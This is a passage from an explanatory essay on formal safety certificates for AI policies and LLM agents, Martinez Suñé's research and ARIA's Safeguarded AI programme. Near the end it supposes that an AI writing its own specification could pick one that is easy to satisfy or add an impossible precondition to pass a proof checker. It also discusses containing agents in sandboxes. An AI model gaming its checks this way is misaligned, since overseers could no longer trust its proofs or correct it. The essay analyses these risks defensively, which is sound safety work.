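The errors could matter a lot, because the fall in W that the theorem guarantees can be very small. In the target design, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step, where H is now the limit on the expected number of steps to the target. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, that is about 0.0000004. Raising γ to 0.999 increases it to about 0.0004, but W can then be as large as 1,000, so even a tiny relative error in V could hide the fall. These are worst cases, and in the halving example W fell by at least 0.94 at each step before x settled.

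The check also becomes harder, because it has to cover every state in the invariant, not a sample, and it needs the probabilities of the next state. For simpler requirements, researchers already train a neural network on sampled states, have a solver search for a state that breaks the conditions, add that state to the training data and repeat. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced formally verified neural value functions for all nine tasks in a benchmark of common safe-control problems. That makes the plan more believable, but according to the 2026 certificate paper, no data-based method yet existed for the full range of requirements that Streett pairs can express.

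A failed check would be hard to interpret in such a system, because it could mean that the policy is unsafe, that the estimate of V is poor, or that the invariant includes states the run can never reach. This ambiguity did not arise in the grid, where the values were exact and the invariant contained only reachable states. The paper treats finding an invariant as a separate problem outside its scope. This is a large omission for safety, since the invariant is what excludes failure.

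### Only certainty counts

The certificate proves that a policy meets its requirement with probability one in the model. The method gave the same result for the grid policy that succeeded 83.3% of the time and the one that succeeded 2.1% of the time. A lower bound on the probability of success would be more useful for the many real systems that have some unavoidable chance of failure.

Other certificates provide a lower bound on the probability of success. In the version Neustroev presents, the certificate is a function that is at most α where the system starts, at least β wherever it is unsafe, and falls on average until the system reaches its target or the unsafe region. The system then reaches the target before anything unsafe with probability at least 1 − α/β, which is 95% if α is 1 and β is 20. In 2025, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, and separately a group led by Thomas Henzinger, published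 certificates with lower bounds for general LTL requirements. The 2026 paper does not connect value functions to these bounds.

Whether an event has probability one can also depend on a detail of the model that an engineer might hardly notice. In the halving example, the noise never exceeds 0.1. If it instead followed a bell curve of similar width, a very large jump would be extremely rare at any given step but certain to happen eventually. The number x would then leave the band again and again, and the probability of settling for good would drop from one to zero.

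### Good policies without a certificate

Some policies meet their requirement with probability one, but neither reward design can produce a certificate for them. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, give a short program that counts down from n to zero, raises n by one and starts again. The program returns to the start forever, but the 2024 version of the certificate, which restricts W inside B, cannot be used to prove this. Kura and Unno removed the restriction, which made a proof possible, and the 2026 paper uses the same looser conditions.

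A value function would still fail on this program. Discounting keeps V, and therefore W, within fixed limits. If W can't exceed 100 and must fall by at least ε at every step of a countdown, no countdown can last longer than 100/ε steps. But in this program the countdowns get longer without limit. The theorem's fixed limit on the expected number of steps is therefore unavoidable with these reward designs.

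*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), by Abate, Ichtchenko, Giacobbe and Roy, describes a case for which no certificate of the kind used in the value-function paper can exist. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. The casino lends money to anyone who runs out, but tilts the coin slightly against gamblers in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt for good, yet the expected time until the first debt is infinite. The paper splits the proof that a system meets its requirement into simpler proofs about reaching certain regions and staying in them. Every system whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and which meets its requirement with probability one, has a certificate of this kind.

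This limitation probably matters less in practice than the need for an invariant and an accurate V. A delivery robot that was certain to arrive but had no upper limit on its expected delivery time would be of little use.

### The extension to LLM agents

Martinez Suñé has announced an extension to LLM agents, but no paper on it appears to be public as of early December 2026. LLM agents would be much more complex than the grid, because an agent's state would have to include its conversation so far and everything its tools can change, such as files or bank accounts. The certificate check needs exact probabilities for how that state will change, and nobody has them. One option would be to prove something about a simplified model of the agent's surroundings.

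Other groups enforce temporal rules on LLM agents while the agents run. Kamath and colleagues (2025) report in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that their system, Agent-C, raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. Blocking a forbidden action can enforce a rule such as "never pay before checking the invoice", because any violation happens at a definite step. It cannot enforce a requirement that the agent eventually pay the invoice, because there is no step at which a monitor could detect a violation. A certificate of the kind Martinez Suñé and his co-authors describe could cover both kinds of rule, if someone could construct one for an LLM agent.

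## What formal guarantees can offer, as of 2026

### What Martinez Suñé has said

Martinez Suñé's own statements about formal guarantees are short and mostly concern the direction of his research. On his Oxford profile, he writes that he wants to bridge formal methods and machine learning so that people can rigorously analyse and certify AI systems. When he closed his Manifund project in 2026, he described his agenda as safety guarantees for "learning-based and agentic systems", which covers both trained policies and LLM agents. He doesn't claim in either place that such guarantees would be enough to make advanced AI safe or could replace other safety work.

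Some of his views appear only in texts he wrote with others. In the SafePlanBench proposal on Manifund, he and Tan Zhi Xuan hypothesized that their planner would improve safety, but acknowledged that their tests might not support this. They also warned that the benchmark might be too narrow to evaluate the safety of LLM agents.

The certificate paper, which Martinez Suñé wrote with four others, relies on the idea that a check is valid no matter how someone found the thing it checks. ARIA states this idea directly in its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". His own profiles and updates don't state it directly.

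On an older homepage, Martinez Suñé wrote that he was moving into "AI safety and AI risk reduction", without naming the risks. In his profiles, homepage and project updates, he gives no view on how soon AI might become dangerous, how likely it is to cause human extinction, or how governments should regulate it.

Some organisations he works with take positions that he does not necessarily share. He and Iván Arcuschin organised AISAR, a scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires that pairs students with established researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended a $77,000 grant for it, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*. AISAR had six scholars in its first edition in late 2025 and planned to have 15 in the next, according to a funding request on Manifund by BAISH, the Buenos Aires group that started the programme. BAISH writes in the same request that more people need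 to work on reducing extinction-level risks.

### The move to ARIA

In October 2025, Martinez Suñé invited a university mailing list to an online talk by Nora Ammann about ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme (Martinez Suñé, *Seminario AISAR*, 2025). Ammann now directs the programme, and Martinez Suñé later joined it as Science + Technology Lead. ARIA gives no start date, but Oxford still listed him as a research associate in April 2026, so he probably moved after that.

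The programme had changed a lot by then. The explanations below come from ARIA, mostly from Ammann and her predecessor David Dalrymple, and Martinez Suñé may not agree with all of them.

Under its original 2024 plan, ARIA would fund purpose-built AI systems for tasks such as balancing a power grid. A "gatekeeper" would let such a system act only with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA said it also wanted successful demonstrations to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. It set aside £18 million for the machine learning the plan required.

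ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive anyway. With the application deadline close, he expected to select no team, and a colleague suggested stopping the process immediately. ARIA moved the £18 million to general tools for modelling and verification.

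A second reason, according to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA turned to making society more resilient instead. On its programme page, ARIA adds that AI progress had disproved a working assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Open availability is a serious problem for the original plan because a gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI system that someone runs without one.

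The new toolkit is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, while people review the parts that need judgement. One planned component is a database that can reject a new entry if it lacks a valid proof. Martinez Suñé's research fits this plan well. The thesis includes supermartingales among the certificates the tools should handle, and, like his paper, it has AI do the hard search for a certificate and a small trusted program check the result. ARIA also funds two of his co-authors, Alessandro Abate for work on certifying AI agents and Mirco Giacobbe for work on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

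ARIA chose cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks cheaper, as its first application area. Its call offered £20 million for work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it, and in the last week the builders study the results and choose their next target. ARIA now reports funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

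### Proofs are about models

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and the world may not match it. Critics point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the result did not cover a defective transistor or the physical process of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

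Defenders accept this, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues proposed monitoring the running system. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is in effect another reply, because it means choosing systems that people can model almost exactly. What ARIA calls "pure cyber" consists of sending bits to code that runs on hardware, so the possible behaviours are bounded and can in principle be described completely. There is good evidence that this can work. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

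But "pure cyber" leaves out deceived employees, badly configured systems and tampering by suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even within that share, the model can't cover everything a system depends on. A compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and processor behaviour is typically documented in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

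Martinez Suñé's experiments avoid the problem to different degrees. The slippery grid in the certificate paper is defined by its table of probabilities, so the model cannot differ from the world it describes, as a model of a real robot's environment could. The symbolic planner faces the problem in full as soon as an LLM writes the starting facts, as the misplaced ball B showed.

Critics add that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and that collecting it can take more resources than any other part of modelling. For example, when scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

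A single false starting fact can ruin a plan, but a certificate covers any run that starts inside its invariant. In the example of the controller that halves x, the starting value could be anything from −0.2 to 100, so a sensor that reads 80 when the true value is 60 would not affect the proof. The assumptions about the noise and the halving rule would still have to be right.

### People and biology

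The objection is strongest when the model has to include living things. Critics of the DNA-screening example given by Dalrymple and colleagues argue that predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person might require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the demand for such a simulation to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

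Defenders object that they don't need to simulate a body to answer the narrower questions they care about, such as whether a DNA synthesis machine can ever produce one of a list of known pathogens. That requires only the list, a program that compares sequences, and a proof that the machine follows the program. The goal is realistic, but the guarantee is much smaller, since it doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

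A cautious model could cover more, for example by treating every sequence as dangerous unless biologists have good evidence that it is harmless. Such a model can be crude and still support a valid guarantee, as long as it never classifies a dangerous sequence as harmless. But it would reject a lot of legitimate research.

The same trade-off applies to the sets of possible human behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. If the set for a self-driving car includes pedestrians stepping into the road at any moment, designers can prove the car safe only at very low speeds. If they leave that behaviour out, the car can drive at a useful speed, but the proof no longer covers collisions with pedestrians who step out suddenly.

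Martinez Suñé has not had to face this choice in his published work on AI. The robot on the grid is alone, and the SafePlanBench problems he described contain no people either. This made exact results possible, but it also means they provide no evidence about whether the approach can cope with people. His planned extension to LLM agents will be harder because if an agent sends an e-mail, for example, the consequences depend on who reads it and what they decide to do.

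### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect model, someone would still have to define which outcomes are unacceptable. Critics use misinformation as an example. A rule that a chatbot must never spread falsehoods would miss a genuine photograph that misleads people because it appears out of context, and a rule against misleading anyone has no agreed formal meaning.

Many useful requirements can be stated without the word "harm". *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, a requirement that fits in one sentence and that hardly anyone would dispute.

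ARIA also wants to express broader requirements, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. With this comparison, harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count against an AI system. But people still have to agree on which outcomes are harmful and how much risk is acceptable. ARIA treats this as a social question as well as a technical one, and wants research on how the people affected could deliberate about it.

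The requirements in Martinez Suñé's projects are complete because the setting is artificial. "Never enter a cell labeled h" has an exact meaning on a grid whose cells the researchers have labeled. In a kitchen, someone would first have to decide, for example, that the table counts as h whenever the robot is holding a knife and a child is nearby.

Even software specifications can be incomplete. ARIA acknowledges that its teams may prove the wrong property or overlook a route of attack, which is why it pays a red team to attack verified software. A successful attack would reveal a gap in the specification or a false assumption, provided the proof checker is sound. If the red team fails, that is weaker evidence that no such flaw exists, since another attacker might succeed.

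### Cheaper proofs

For decades, the main practical objection to formal verification was how much labor it took. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year, which would be far too slow for most commercial software.

AI has quickly made long proofs far easier to produce. In a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, but only 27% in Lean. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But mathematicians had known exactly what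 they wanted to prove since 1859, and nobody has a comparable statement of what an AI agent must never do.

Ammann also concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that, although AI may speed up the search for proofs, getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Critics had predicted that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling.

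Making proofs easier to produce could make bad specifications a bigger problem. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true if people have already decided on the specification. An AI system that also writes the specification could choose one that is easy to satisfy, or add an impossible precondition like the "9 equals 10" in the Horus manual. People would then have to find the flaw among far more formal text than they could read. ARIA's planned tools are meant to point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

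Users also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company has verified that model or a different one. ARIA lists possible remedies from cryptography and secure hardware, but considers them unfinished. Martinez Suñé's certificates have the same weakness. If a developer retrains a policy after the check, the certificate may no longer apply, and someone has to run the check again.

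Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". ARIA's programme now concentrates on the kind of work he supports, and its aim of containing AI agents is also relevant to AI safety. To prove that an agent can't get out of a restricted computing environment, engineers need a model of the environment's code and hardware, but they don't need to understand the agent's neural network. This is more achievable than proving that the agent is safe, but an agent needs some access to the outside world to be useful. If it is allowed to send e-mail, it can send a harmful message without escaping the environment.
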